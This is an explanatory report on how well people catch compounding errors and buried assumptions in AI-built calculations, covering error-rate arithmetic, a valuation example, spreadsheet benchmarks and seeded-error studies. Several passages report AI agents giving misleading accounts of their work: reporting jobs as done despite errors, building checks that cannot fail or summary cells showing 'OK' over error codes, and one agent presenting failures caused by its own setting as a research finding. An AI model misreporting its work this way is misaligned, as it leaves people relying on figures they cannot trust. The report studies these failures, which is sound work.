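# Human review of AI-generated calculations: how well people catch compounding errors and buried assumptions

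## What is a reviewer asked to check, and how does one error spread?

In human review of AI-generated calculations, a person checks quantitative work produced by an AI system, such as a budget, demand forecast, statistical analysis or business valuation, before anyone relies on it. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a spreadsheet or a code interpreter, now build entire pieces of work like these from a page of instructions. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 101 such jobs, the largest of which would take an experienced human modeller an estimated 33 hours. Few managers will repeat 33 hours of work to check it, so they ask somebody to look it over. How much protection that gives depends on what the reviewer looks at and how errors spread through the work.

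A calculation chain is quantitative work in which later figures are calculated from earlier ones. In a spreadsheet that values a company, for example, one cell holds last year's cash flow, the money the business had left after paying its costs and investments, and another holds an expected growth rate. Formulas use these to project the cash flow for each of the next ten years, convert each year's amount into today's money, and add the results into a single value. A buyer may read only the cell with that final value. An error in an early cell can spread to all the cells that depend on it. An error that spreads this way and changes the final figure is called a compounding error.

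### The reviewer's job

Reviewers spend most of their effort reading formulas, opening each distinct one to check whether it computes what its label describes. They also trace inputs, such as a tax rate or an opening balance, back to their source documents. Sometimes an input can't be traced. Pryor (2008), in *Correctness is not enough*, describes a spreadsheet whose users would open a second workbook, change its settings, copy the results across and close it, often without saving. Nobody could tell afterwards which assumptions had produced the copied numbers.

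Reviewers also test totals with reconciliation checks, which compare two figures that must agree, such as assets against liabilities plus equity. Yeldham (2021), in *Intro to Financial Modelling part 12*, gives the example of fixed assets added up by accounting class and again by tax class. Careful modellers build these checks into the workbook, so a cell turns red when one fails.

Judging assumptions takes knowledge of the business, such as whether 5% growth is a sensible expectation for this company. DfE Analytical Services' *Workbook worksheets and formula design*, a standard for analysts at the UK Department for Education, requires a recorded basis for every input assumption and calls for a record of sign-off for the riskiest. A buried assumption is a choice by the modeller that affects the result but isn't stated where a reviewer would look. Reviewers miss buried assumptions for different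 reasons than they miss other errors. The last step is sign-off, when the reviewer accepts the work for use. Any error still in the work at that point is an escaped error.

ICAEW's *How to Review a Spreadsheet*, a 2021 guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, divides the review into five stages, from a first impression of the workbook down to single formulas. It says that a large spreadsheet may hold thousands of distinct formulas and that reviewers won't have time to test them all, so they should focus on the critical areas. Chaning-Pearce (2021), in *Intro to Financial Modelling*, puts the professional review of a high-stakes model at 150 hours or more, but assumes that most reviewers have between 2 and 16. The book advises them to start from the cash flow, profit and balance sheet, try extreme inputs, and leave cell-by-cell reading until the end. So reviewers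 who sign off an ordinary model have rarely read every formula in it.

All of this requires a statement of what the calculation was supposed to do. Pryor describes a review that depended on whether a spreadsheet handled capital allowances (tax relief on investment) correctly, but nobody would say what the correct treatment was. The developer had only been told to do the same as another spreadsheet, which had no documentation and had come from a competitor in dubious circumstances. A reviewer in this position can confirm little more than that the formulas run.

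People use "audit" for both review before use and audit by sample, but the two differ. An auditor who samples checks some items from a large body of finished work and estimates how common errors are in the rest. This works for ten thousand separate invoices, where an error in one doesn't affect the others, but it works badly for a chain of calculations. If one formula in 300 is wrong, a random sample of 30 has a one-in-ten chance of including it, so a clean sample gives little assurance about a final figure that depends on all 300. The reviewer of a chain has to answer for one particular number before anyone bases a decision on it. The "model audit" that banks often request before lending is, as Yeldham describes it, a very thorough review before use. ICAEW warns that a colleague's quick check can also come to be called an audit.

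### Five kinds of error

Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, sorts the errors that make a result wrong into mechanical errors, logic errors and omissions. Misread instructions and unsuitable assumptions should be separate categories here, because a reviewer can read every formula and still miss them.

- Slips of arithmetic or typing. The modeller types 2,740 for 2,470, or points a formula at the cell above the right one.
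- Wrong formula logic. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but the modeller divides the yearly $36,500 by twelve and charges $3,041.67 to each month, an example from Poeltl and colleagues.
- Misread instructions. The same researchers found AI agents that, faced with a bi-weekly pay schedule, paid staff a full month's salary twice a month.
- Omissions. In an exercise that Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, describes, participants costing the labour for a wall forgot that each crew had two workers, which halves the bill.
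- Unsuitable assumptions. Revenue growth of 10% a year may be reasonable for a year or two, as ICAEW remarks, but over ten years it makes the company 2.6 times its starting size, and competitors are unlikely to sit and watch.

The types of error are not always easy to tell apart. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes three participants who added expenses to revenue when they should have subtracted them. One researcher classified this as a logic error and the other as a mechanical error, and they had to talk it through. For a reviewer, the more useful distinction is whether the error is visible in the spreadsheet. A reviewer can see a formula that refers to the wrong cell. But if someone misread an instruction, the formulas may be flawless and still calculate the wrong thing, and an omitted cost does not appear at all. Panko concludes that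 people who examine only the spreadsheet will probably miss many errors, perhaps most, and that they also need the requirements and the design.

Hardcoding a number means typing it directly into a formula instead of a labelled input cell. This bad habit falls outside the list because it does no immediate harm. In Pryor's example, a maximum age of 65 appears in many formulas. The results are right until the maximum changes, and then somebody has to search every formula for numbers that might derive from 65.

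### How errors accumulate

Let p be the chance that any one formula is wrong, and n the number of formulas. Each formula is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, so that a mistake in one formula makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, all n are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each formula independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, a rate at the low end of what studies of human modellers report, the chance of at least one error is 63% in a model with 100 formulas and 95% in one with 300. At one error per thousand formulas, the chance is also 95% in a model with 3,000 formulas, the size Yeldham suggests for a big financial model.

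The n in the expression counts unique formulas, because a modeller who copies one formula along a row has made only one decision. One workbook that Pryor reviewed had 144,378 formula cells but only 284 unique formulas, for which the expression gives a 94% chance of at least one error. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, many people told of a 5% error rate per formula guess that the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. The chance is already 40% with ten formulas and over 99% with a hundred.

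Errors may not be independent, because they tend to come in clumps. A modeller who misunderstands depreciation will get several formulas wrong together. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) discusses a set of 50 working spreadsheets in which one mistake affected about ten cells on average. Counting unique formulas removes the clumps that come from copying, but not those that come from misunderstanding. Suppose that 300 formulas fall into 30 groups of ten, and that each group has a 1% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely right. The chance of at least one error is then 26%, compared with 95% if each formula independently had a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected number of wrong formulas is 3 in both cases, so clumping means that fewer models have errors, but those that do have more of them on average.

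AI output shows the same pattern. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests AI systems on business workbooks. On its financial-modelling tasks, which require about 1,160 cells each, the best of eight models got about 90% of the cells right. If errors were independent, the model would almost never produce a perfect workbook, but it did so in 34% of tasks. The wrong cells must therefore be concentrated in certain workbooks, as happens when one wrong cell causes errors in everything computed from it.

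Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same expression to AI models working step by step. A model that gets 99% of steps right has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. They assume that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself, then show that the first assumption fails. They had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show this decline.

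A smaller objection to using a single rate p is that long, nested formulas are more error-prone than short ones, as *Complexity Metrics for Spreadsheet Models* (2008) points out. Varying the rate with complexity would be more accurate, but it barely changes the chance of at least one error. If 90 formulas have an error rate of 0.5% and ten difficult ones 5.5%, the average is still 1% and that chance rises from 63% to 64%. The varying rate matters more for deciding where to look, since those ten formulas account for more than half of the expected errors.

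### One wrong cell in a valuation

The accumulation formula gives the chance that something is wrong, but how wrong the answer is depends on where the error is. Suppose the company in the earlier example had a cash flow of 100 last year, and the modeller expects it to grow by 5% a year for ten years and by 2% a year after that. Both rates use the same inflation cell, which should hold 2%. The first rate is 3% real growth plus inflation, and the second is inflation alone. If the cell holds 3% by mistake, the growth rates become 6% and 3%.

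Two steps turn these cash flows into a value. One is discounting, which converts future money into today's money. A sum due in a year is worth less than the same sum now, because money in hand could earn a return. At a discount rate of 9%, the modeller divides by 1.09 for each year of waiting, so a payment of 100 is worth about 92 today if it arrives in one year and 42 if it arrives in ten. The other step gives all the years after the tenth a single figure, the terminal value, which is the cash flow of year eleven divided by the gap between the discount rate and the long-run growth rate. The terminal value is 166.1 ÷ 0.07, or about 2,374, with the right inflation figure and 184.5 ÷ 0.06, or about 3,074, with the wrong one.

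| | Inflation 2% (right) | Inflation 3% (wrong) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow in year ten | 162.9 | 179.1 | +10% |
| Terminal value, at year ten | 2,373.5 | 3,074.3 | +30% |
| Terminal value in today's money | 1,002.6 | 1,298.6 | +30% |
| Years one to ten in today's money | 818.8 | 860.5 | +5% |
| Value of the company | 1,821.4 | 2,159.1 | +19% |

One point of inflation raised the value of the later years by 30% and the price of the company by 19%. It had two effects, which multiply. Ten years of faster growth raised the cash flow by a tenth, and the gap in the divisor shrank from seven percentage points to six, which alone adds a sixth.

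Every total still adds up. The yearly amounts sum to the value of the company, and in a full model the balance sheet would balance too, because both sides of each reconciliation check draw on the same bad cell. Reading the formulas would not reveal the error, since they are all correct. The reviewer has to trace the 3% to its source or ask whether it is sensible. The arithmetic is the same whether the 3% came from a typing slip, a misread brief that led to a forecast for the wrong country, or an economist's honest but poor guess.

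Other errors do make the checks fail. Poeltl and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must model a company's financial statements for each of 3,653 days. If a single $100 expense fails to reduce cash, the cash balance is wrong on every later day and the balance sheet no longer balances, because the expense has lowered profit without lowering assets. A reviewer would see the check fail, unless somebody had typed in a balancing figure to make it pass, a practice ICAEW tells reviewers to look for. Errors are harder to spot in the valuation at the end of the same task. Each step is simple, but skipping one still leaves a reasonable-looking number. The task asks for the company's value on 20 July 2027, but Excel's standard function gives it as of 31 December 2026. If the agent doesn't carry the result forward by those 201 days, the value would be 4.6% too low at a discount rate of 9%.

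### Errors that cancel or fade

The best field evidence suggests that many spreadsheet errors have little or no effect on the results, although Panko (2000) holds that an error almost anywhere in a spreadsheet will make the bottom line wrong. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008), Powell, Lawson and Baker audited 25 spreadsheets in use at five organisations, put 381 queries to the people who had built them, and confirmed 117 errors. They then corrected each error and recorded how much the most important cell that depended on it changed. In 47 cases it did not change, often because the formula pointed at a wrong cell that happened to hold the same value as the right one. They could express the effect of 66 other errors as a percentage, and it was less than 10% for 47 of them and more than 100% for four. The largest error in money was over $100 million.

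The valuation shows why effects vary so much. If the modeller overlooks a one-off cost of 10 in year one, the company's value is too high by 9, or 0.5%. The same omission in year ten makes the value too high by 66, because the terminal value grows from that year's figure.

Errors can also offset each other. Suppose that, along with the wrong inflation figure, somebody types the discount rate as 10% instead of 9%. The two errors nearly cancel out, because one makes growth too fast and the other discounts it too heavily. The company is valued at 1,836, within 1% of the correct 1,821. A reviewer who catches and corrects only the inflation error makes the answer worse, lowering the value to 1,582, which is 13% too low.

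So even a right answer does not prove that the steps are right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 solutions that AI models had written to hard physics questions. Of the 154 with a correct final answer, 24 contained an error in the reasoning that someone marking from an answer key would have missed. Most of these errors did little harm because they were in side remarks or in false starts that the model repaired, but seven were numerical or algebraic errors that happened not to change the answer.

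The reviewer of a forecast has no answer key and can only check whether the figure looks plausible. Results from Powell and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much this check helps. Of the 113 errors with a measurable percentage effect, 94 (83%) changed the result by less than 10%, and few people can tell by eye that a valuation is 10% out. If a model of 100 formulas has a 63% chance of containing an error, and any faulty model has one error typical of these, then a plausible final figure lowers the chance that the model is faulty from 63% to 59%. The spreadsheets in the study were already in use, and their builders had presumably fixed the worst mistakes, so the check should be somewhat more useful on a raw draft.

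A glance does catch gross errors. Chaning-Pearce shows a wind farm model with expenses of £4 million against revenue of £75 million, which anyone who knows the industry would question at once. An annual cost charged in full every quarter also stands out, because it is four times too big. Panko thinks people should check whether results look reasonable, since it takes so little effort, but he classes this check among "whiskey cures", named after a popular cold remedy that doesn't work. Modellers who find a few errors this way feel they are good at it, while those who find none conclude that the model is free of errors.

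## What do AI systems get wrong in long calculations?

On short office tasks, the best AI systems now make almost no errors. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint that agents had to do from screenshots, using only clicks and keystrokes. The best models scored 98%, and about two points higher with code tools instead of the browser. Most of the lost points came from values the agents had misread on the screen, and the agents usually reported the job as done anyway.

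Long jobs go wrong far more often than short ones, partly because small error rates add up over many steps. Long jobs also require decisions that have already been made in a short task, such as what to build, how to lay it out and what an imprecise instruction means.

### Building a whole spreadsheet

The fullest evidence comes from MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 spreadsheet tasks that Poeltl and colleagues published in 2026. Finance specialists wrote every task from scratch. The agent receives a workbook containing instructions, assumptions (several hundred in some tasks) and questions with blank answer cells, and must build a spreadsheet model to answer them. Some tasks require a company valuation or a debt schedule, and others a comparison of renting and buying a home. The specialists rated 20 tasks Hard, 30 Medium-Hard, and the rest Easy or Medium.

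The researchers tested eight models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. They ran each model in up to four kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools: the companies' own chat products, coding tools, Excel add-ins and a harness the researchers wrote. This made more than 20 agents, and each attempted each task once.

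To pass, a workbook must answer every question correctly and be reasonably well modelled. The researchers drew up 129 criteria, such as stating units, keeping assumptions in one place and leaving no hardcoded numbers in formulas. Between 105 and 126 of them apply to any one task. The criteria have four levels of importance, and a passing workbook may break at most one at the top level, two at the second, three at the third and two at the lowest. Fixed rules check 20 criteria, and an AI judge checks the other 109. On 12 workbooks that experts also marked, the judge missed 11% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that the workbooks met, so it errs towards leniency.

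The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Many of the weaker agents passed none.

The 16% figure understates how often the agents get the numbers right, because many workbooks with correct answers fail on the other criteria. The top agents get most Easy tasks right. The most accurate agent answered every question correctly on 59% of tasks rated Medium or harder, and on 45% of Hard tasks. This measure is also strict, since one wrong answer out of a hundred or more counts as a failure. Still, someone who commissions hard models from the best agent should expect at least one wrong figure in more than half of the workbooks.

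Nobody knows how human modellers would do on the same tasks. The researchers decided against a human baseline because the result would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work first. The pass rate therefore shows how far AI systems fall short of a professional standard, which people may often miss as well.

The eight models do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Results from Vals AI, a company that compares AI models, suggest modest gains from new versions on this kind of work. On its *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, Claude Opus rose from 69.4% in version 4.8 to 73.6% in version 5 and 75.9% in version 5.5. OpenAI's Sol models fell slightly, from 72.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 70.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol, while the cost per test dropped from $6.01 to $1.14. Claude Fable 5.2 led Vals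 AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*, which covers financial analysts' research tasks, with 69.5% in November 2026.

### Why the answers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues went through every attempt with a wrong answer and looked for the cause.

| Cause | Share of faulty attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Simple interest, where the instructions asked for the Canadian method of compounding |
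| Lack of professional judgment | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line stood unused |
| Delivery and technical failures | 15% | A finished workbook with every answer cell blank |
| Implementation errors | 11% | 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46, so the last one is missing |
| Missing sense checks | 2% | A share of customers that grew past 100%, making the market about 50 times too large |

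Misreadings can be expensive. On an unpaid balance at 6% a year, simple interest adds 60% over ten years, while compounding twice a year, as Canadian mortgages do, adds 81%. Errors of judgment can reverse a conclusion. One agent's formula correctly subtracted one cell from another, but it compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budget figure that excluded it. Suppose that the company made $10 million of gross profit and $1 million of other operating income, against a budget of $10.5 million. The agent would report that the company had beaten its budget by $500,000, when it had fallen short by the same amount.

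The causes of error differ between stronger and weaker models. Among the 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models, misreadings and poor judgment account for 85% of the faulty attempts, and errors in building or delivering the workbook account for 13%. Among the eight agents built on Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen, the figures are 52% and 47%. According to the researchers, the stronger agents make far fewer building errors but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgment.

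The second half of that finding needs caution. The shares add up to 100%, so each attempt seems to be counted under only one cause. A weak agent whose formulas broke may also have misread the instructions, but the count would not show it. Stronger models may therefore be better at reading instructions than the comparison suggests. This makes little difference to a reviewer, who is concerned with the errors left in the workbook.

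When the agent is strong, a careful reading of the formulas catches few of those errors. It does catch the missing loan payment, because the reviewer can count the columns and find 45. To find the wrong interest method, the reviewer has to compare the model with the instructions, and only someone who knows how companies manage their debt will notice the unused credit line. A misreading also doesn't leave an odd formula in an otherwise regular row, because an agent that misunderstands a rule tends to apply the misunderstanding across the whole row.

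The agents do well even on long tasks when the instructions leave little to interpret. Most answered all or nearly all questions correctly on tasks with well-known mechanics, such as bond pricing, and on tasks with explicit rules. On one Hard task with explicit rules, which involved sorting logistics data into categories, every agent's answers matched the reference solution.

*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) traced the failures of one financial research agent already in use, which got 20 of 27 test runs wrong. Thirteen of the 20 failures could be fixed by whoever wrote the agent's standing instructions, and three needed a repair to its tools. A better model alone would have fixed only four. The proportions are rough because the 27 runs cover nine questions, each run three times. But they are consistent with the spreadsheet results, where a more capable model gets the formulas right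 and still answers a different question from the one the client had in mind.

### A model with 3,653 days

The daily model mentioned earlier, a Medium-Hard task, shows how these errors affect a long calculation. It covers ten years and comes with 130 questions, and the researchers estimate that the task would take an experienced modeller about nine hours.

Each day's opening cash is the previous day's closing cash, so if the agent forgets to deduct a $100 expense on the first day, the balance is still $100 too high on the last day.

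A wrong rule does more damage than a forgotten item because it adds a new error each time the agent applies it. In this task, some costs are stated as a daily average, although the company incurs them only from Monday to Friday. A cost that averages $100 a day totals $700 a week, so the agent should charge $140 each weekday. If it charges $100 instead, it records only $500 a week. This overstates cash by another $200 every week, or about $104,000 after ten years.

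A balance check catches the forgotten deduction but not the weekday error, which makes profit and cash wrong by the same amount.

Excel's NPV function, which adds up future amounts in today's money, can value the company at the wrong date. The function takes a discount rate and a list of amounts, but no dates, and it treats the first amount as arriving one period after the valuation date. When the monthly amounts begin in January 2027, it therefore values the company as of 31 December 2026. That date is a buried assumption, because it appears nowhere in the formula. The valuation date in the task is 201 days later, so the agent has to multiply the result by (1 + r)^(201/365), where r is the yearly discount rate. At 9% the factor is about 1.049, so a company worth $80 million on the July date would appear as $76.3 million if the agent left this step out.

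The discount rate also has to be consistent with the value it produces. Modellers often use the weighted average cost of capital, which is the average return that lenders and shareholders expect, weighted by how much of the company each group finances. The weights depend on the value of the shares, which the valuation is meant to estimate. Suppose a company has $40 million of debt at 5%, its shareholders expect 12%, and the agent first guesses that the shares are worth $60 million. The average is 9.2%. If the valuation then puts the shares at $80 million, shareholders finance two thirds of the company, and the average should have been 9.7%. The agent must redo the valuation with the new rate, which lowers the value, and repeat until the share value it assumes matches the one it calculates. An agent that stops after one round reports $80 million, which is too high because the 9.2% rate assumed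 the shares were worth $60 million.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol in Excel built the daily balance sheet wrongly, which left its cash out by about 47 million, and mishandled the loop between rate and value. Kimi K3 made the task smaller by modelling 120 months instead of 3,653 days. When asked for the cash movement in share capital and additional paid-in capital, which was 26.4 million, seven agents gave the balance, 933.6 million. A reviewer who had asked a second agent to repeat the work could have got the same wrong figure twice.

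The one correct workbook still failed the benchmark. Its formulas fix the dates and the ten-year horizon, and it breaks when important inputs change substantially. A client who reran it next year with a later start date would have to edit it by hand and could easily introduce new errors.

### Tidy workbooks and checks that always pass

Reviewers can learn little about a workbook's accuracy from its appearance. Poeltl and colleagues found that as tasks got harder, agents gave more wrong answers but kept handing in complete, well-structured workbooks with live formulas, a cover page and rows of checks. The researchers also score each workbook out of 100 for the criteria it meets, weighted by importance, but warn that an unusable workbook can score high. An agent that returned the input file untouched would generally get around 50.

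Nearly every agent builds a sheet of automatic checks, usually with one cell that shows whether all of them passed. Many of these checks cannot fail. In one task, GPT-6 Astra forecast each item as the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between those years' lowest and highest values, as an average always does. Other checks compare the results with figures from the same workbook, which confirms that the arithmetic is consistent, but an implausible cash balance can pass all of them.

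Some summary cells are wrong. Grok 4.6 wrote one that shows "OK" if no cell contains the word "FAIL". A broken check displays an Excel error code instead of that word, so the summary still shows "OK". The researchers found this fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents. In one by Claude Opus 5, the summary showed that all checks had passed while the debt calculation contained error codes.

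On harder tasks, agents also write formulas that few people could follow. On one Hard task, Claude Fable 5.1 got the right answers with nested formulas spread over roughly 150,000 cells. Agents that put their logic into long single-cell formulas leave out the intermediate rows that would let a reviewer see where a figure went wrong. On hard tasks, they also write fewer notes explaining the formulas.

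### When a summary feeds a decision

Many calculation chains begin before there is a spreadsheet, when an AI system summarizes long documents for the next step. Compounding errors can start in that summary even if it contains no false statements. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data analyses, calls compounding errors "cascade errors" and distinguishes them from mistakes that originate in the step itself.

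In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a summary changes an investment judgment. They took 300 extracts from quarterly filings, in which managers discuss the company's results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors, all from large US companies. A small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its length. To compare verdicts, the researchers had a second model judge both the summary and the full document as bearish (pointing to a loss of more than 5% on the shares over the next quarter), bullish (a gain of more than 5%) or neutral (anything in between).

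A model may reach a different verdict even when no summary is involved, so the researchers also had it read the full documents again. Rereading changed 7.0% of the verdicts on filings and 5.7% of those on calls, compared with 31.5% and 24.9% when the summary replaced the document. All four figures are averages over the two models that gave the verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

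The summaries mainly lost context. The researchers split the filings into single facts and labelled each one as a headline, as context that qualifies a headline, or as background. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings and 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context to summaries that had changed a verdict restored the original verdict in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of background or random facts restored it in 16% to 19%.

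In one case, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin said on a call that their potential business from Golden Dome, an American missile defence project, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that older programmes could still bring losses. One summary of the call listed munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The deciding model was bullish when given this summary, but neutral when given either the full transcript or a different model's summary that kept both reservations. Someone checking the first summary against the transcript would have found that the transcript covered each topic in the summary.

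A changed verdict is not always worse, since the verdict based on the full document may also be wrong. But Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the changes do harm. They tried their summaries in a commercial product that forecasts share returns, and compared its forecasts with the actual returns. From their figures, the correlation was about an eighth lower with plain summaries than with the original documents. With a more careful method, which drafts two summaries and checks their disagreements against the source, it was 8.3% higher than with the originals. In the main experiment, both deciding models were small and cheap, and no human investors took part, which limits the findings. When the researchers told the summarising model to keep the details needed to interpret each point, the share of changed verdicts on filings fell to 21.2%, still three times the rate from rereading.

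### Analytical work graded by hand

A program can mark a spreadsheet when each question has one right answer, but a person has to read a research plan or a written analysis. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and had people review the results (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece.

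The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their output length too tightly, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The percentage and its explanation would have looked plausible to a reader, who would have had to check the experiment's configuration to discover that the output limit caused the failures.

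Epoch repeated the exercise in November 2026 with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

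## How many errors do people find in a spreadsheet?

People who search a spreadsheet for errors usually find between half and two thirds of them. Researchers measure this share, called the detection rate, by planting, or "seeding", errors in a spreadsheet and counting how many a reviewer finds. Because they know where each seeded error is, they can also count the ones that everybody misses. The main experiments date from 1993 to 2010 and used spreadsheets built by people, not AI systems.

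### Experiments with seeded errors

Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet seeded with eight errors. The students first worked alone, then reviewed it again in 20 groups of three. Alone, they found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight. The groups found 83%, but every error they listed was one that a member had already found alone. One group left out an error that a member had found.

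The students had to keep looking for 45 minutes. *Compliance-Appropriate Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2006) adds a result that the original paper left out. Another group could stop when they felt they had done all they could. They stopped after 32 minutes on average and found 52% of the errors.

Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, tested whether a spreadsheet's format affects how well people find errors. They planted eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet and had 113 MBA students look for them. Four groups saw an ordinary spreadsheet, on paper or on screen, with or without its formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type under its result. The students found about half of the errors. Those with paper found more than those with only a screen, but took longer. The fifth group's printout did not help them find errors,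 though it seemed to reduce false alarms, which are correct items marked as wrong.

Students who could see the formulas did no better than students who saw only the numbers. This is odd, since reading formulas is most of a reviewer's job. One possible reason is that a reader can often recompute a total on a single page from the figures around it, which is not practical in a workbook with thousands of cells.

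Aurigemma and Panko (2014) report in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection* that people found an average of 63% of the errors across eight experiments with 982 participants. Panko later reported an average of 60% across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Individual results range from 37% to 72%, depending on the participants and the errors the researchers had planted.

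Programmers do worse when they check software. According to Panko, a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors in program code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes an experiment in which individuals found 23% of the errors and teams of three found 44% on average. The spreadsheet reviewers probably did better because their spreadsheets were easier to read than the code. Panko expects detection rates to fall in more complex spreadsheets, so 63% may be too high for a large financial model.

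### Which errors people miss

The lowest detection rate comes from a study of fairly experienced users. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a master's thesis by Warren Anderson, who planted 15 errors and recruited 65 people with an average of 6.8 years' spreadsheet experience. The participants found 37% of the errors. The table shows nine of the 15.

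| Seeded error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| A formula leaves out a variable | 58% |
| A formula contains the number 25 instead of the cell reference C25 | 55% |
| A formula covers only part of the range it should | 52% |
| A formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| A formula adds where it should multiply | 38% |
| A typing error in the data | 32% |
| A number stored as text, which Excel may leave out of a sum | 15% |
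| A faulty VLOOKUP, a function that finds a value in a table | 6% |
| A date problem connected with the year 2000 | 2% |

None of the 15 errors had a detection rate above 58%. Spotting most of the rarely found ones requires knowing how the software works. A number stored as text looks like any other number, and an incorrect VLOOKUP formula can look reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the function's rules.

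In Panko's 1999 experiment, people found close to 90% of typing and pointing slips in short formulas, but far fewer of the same slips in long formulas, and far fewer logic errors and omissions. Anderson's results don't necessarily contradict the finding on omissions, even though the omitted variable was the error people found most often. That variable was missing from a formula they could read, whereas a forgotten category of cost may leave nothing to read.

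People also miss errors they don't think are part of the job. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, planted 42 errors in a three-sheet workbook, including four clerical ones such as misspellings. Professionals corrected 17% of the clerical errors and students 11%. Most of the professionals considered such errors irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same workbook, researchers told 228 students that there might be spelling errors, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Misspellings rarely matter in a forecast, but reviewers could overlook an assumption in the same way if they think their job is to check formulas.

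People who find an error don't always fix it correctly. One formula in the workbook took a figure from the wrong cell and multiplied it by four to convert it from quarterly to yearly. The right cell already held a yearly figure, so the formula needed a new cell reference and no multiplication. Five of the 13 professionals made both changes. Another six noticed that something was wrong but fixed it incorrectly. Four of those six corrected the cell reference but kept the multiplication, which made the expense four times too large.

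### Experience and coverage

The evidence on experience is mixed. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), an earlier experiment by Galletta and others, 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students looked for up to two errors in each of six spreadsheets. On average, they found 56% of the errors. The accountants found slightly more than the students. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

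Bishop and McDaid did find an effect of expertise. Their 13 professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of all errors in an average of 28 minutes, while 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58% in 36 minutes. For formula errors, the figures were 79% and 63%. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the earlier experiment may have missed the effect because its participants rated their own expertise. Their own comparison also has weaknesses, because the professional group was small and worked in their own time, while the students worked in class. A gain of about 15 percentage points is plausible, but the professionals still left more than a quarter of the errors uncorrected.

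The students corrected one error more often than the professionals did (58% compared with 38%). The formula warned when spending exceeded a limit, but the modeller had typed the limit as 7,000 instead of the 70,000 given in a note on the sheet. Nearly all the professionals opened the cell twice. Those who fixed the error spent about 12 to 14 seconds there each time, and those who didn't spent slightly less. Bishop and McDaid think the professionals may have understood the logic so easily that they didn't examine the number.

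The researchers also recorded which cells each person selected. The number of cells people selected accounts for 64% of the variation in how many errors they corrected. This fits Panko's result that people who could stop early found fewer errors. It doesn't prove that selecting more cells leads to more corrections, because careful or interested people may do both.

### Whether the results apply outside the laboratory

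Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, question how relevant laboratory results are to real-world spreadsheet use. Most participants were students, the spreadsheets were small, the researchers had invented the errors, and nobody lost money if an error went unnoticed.

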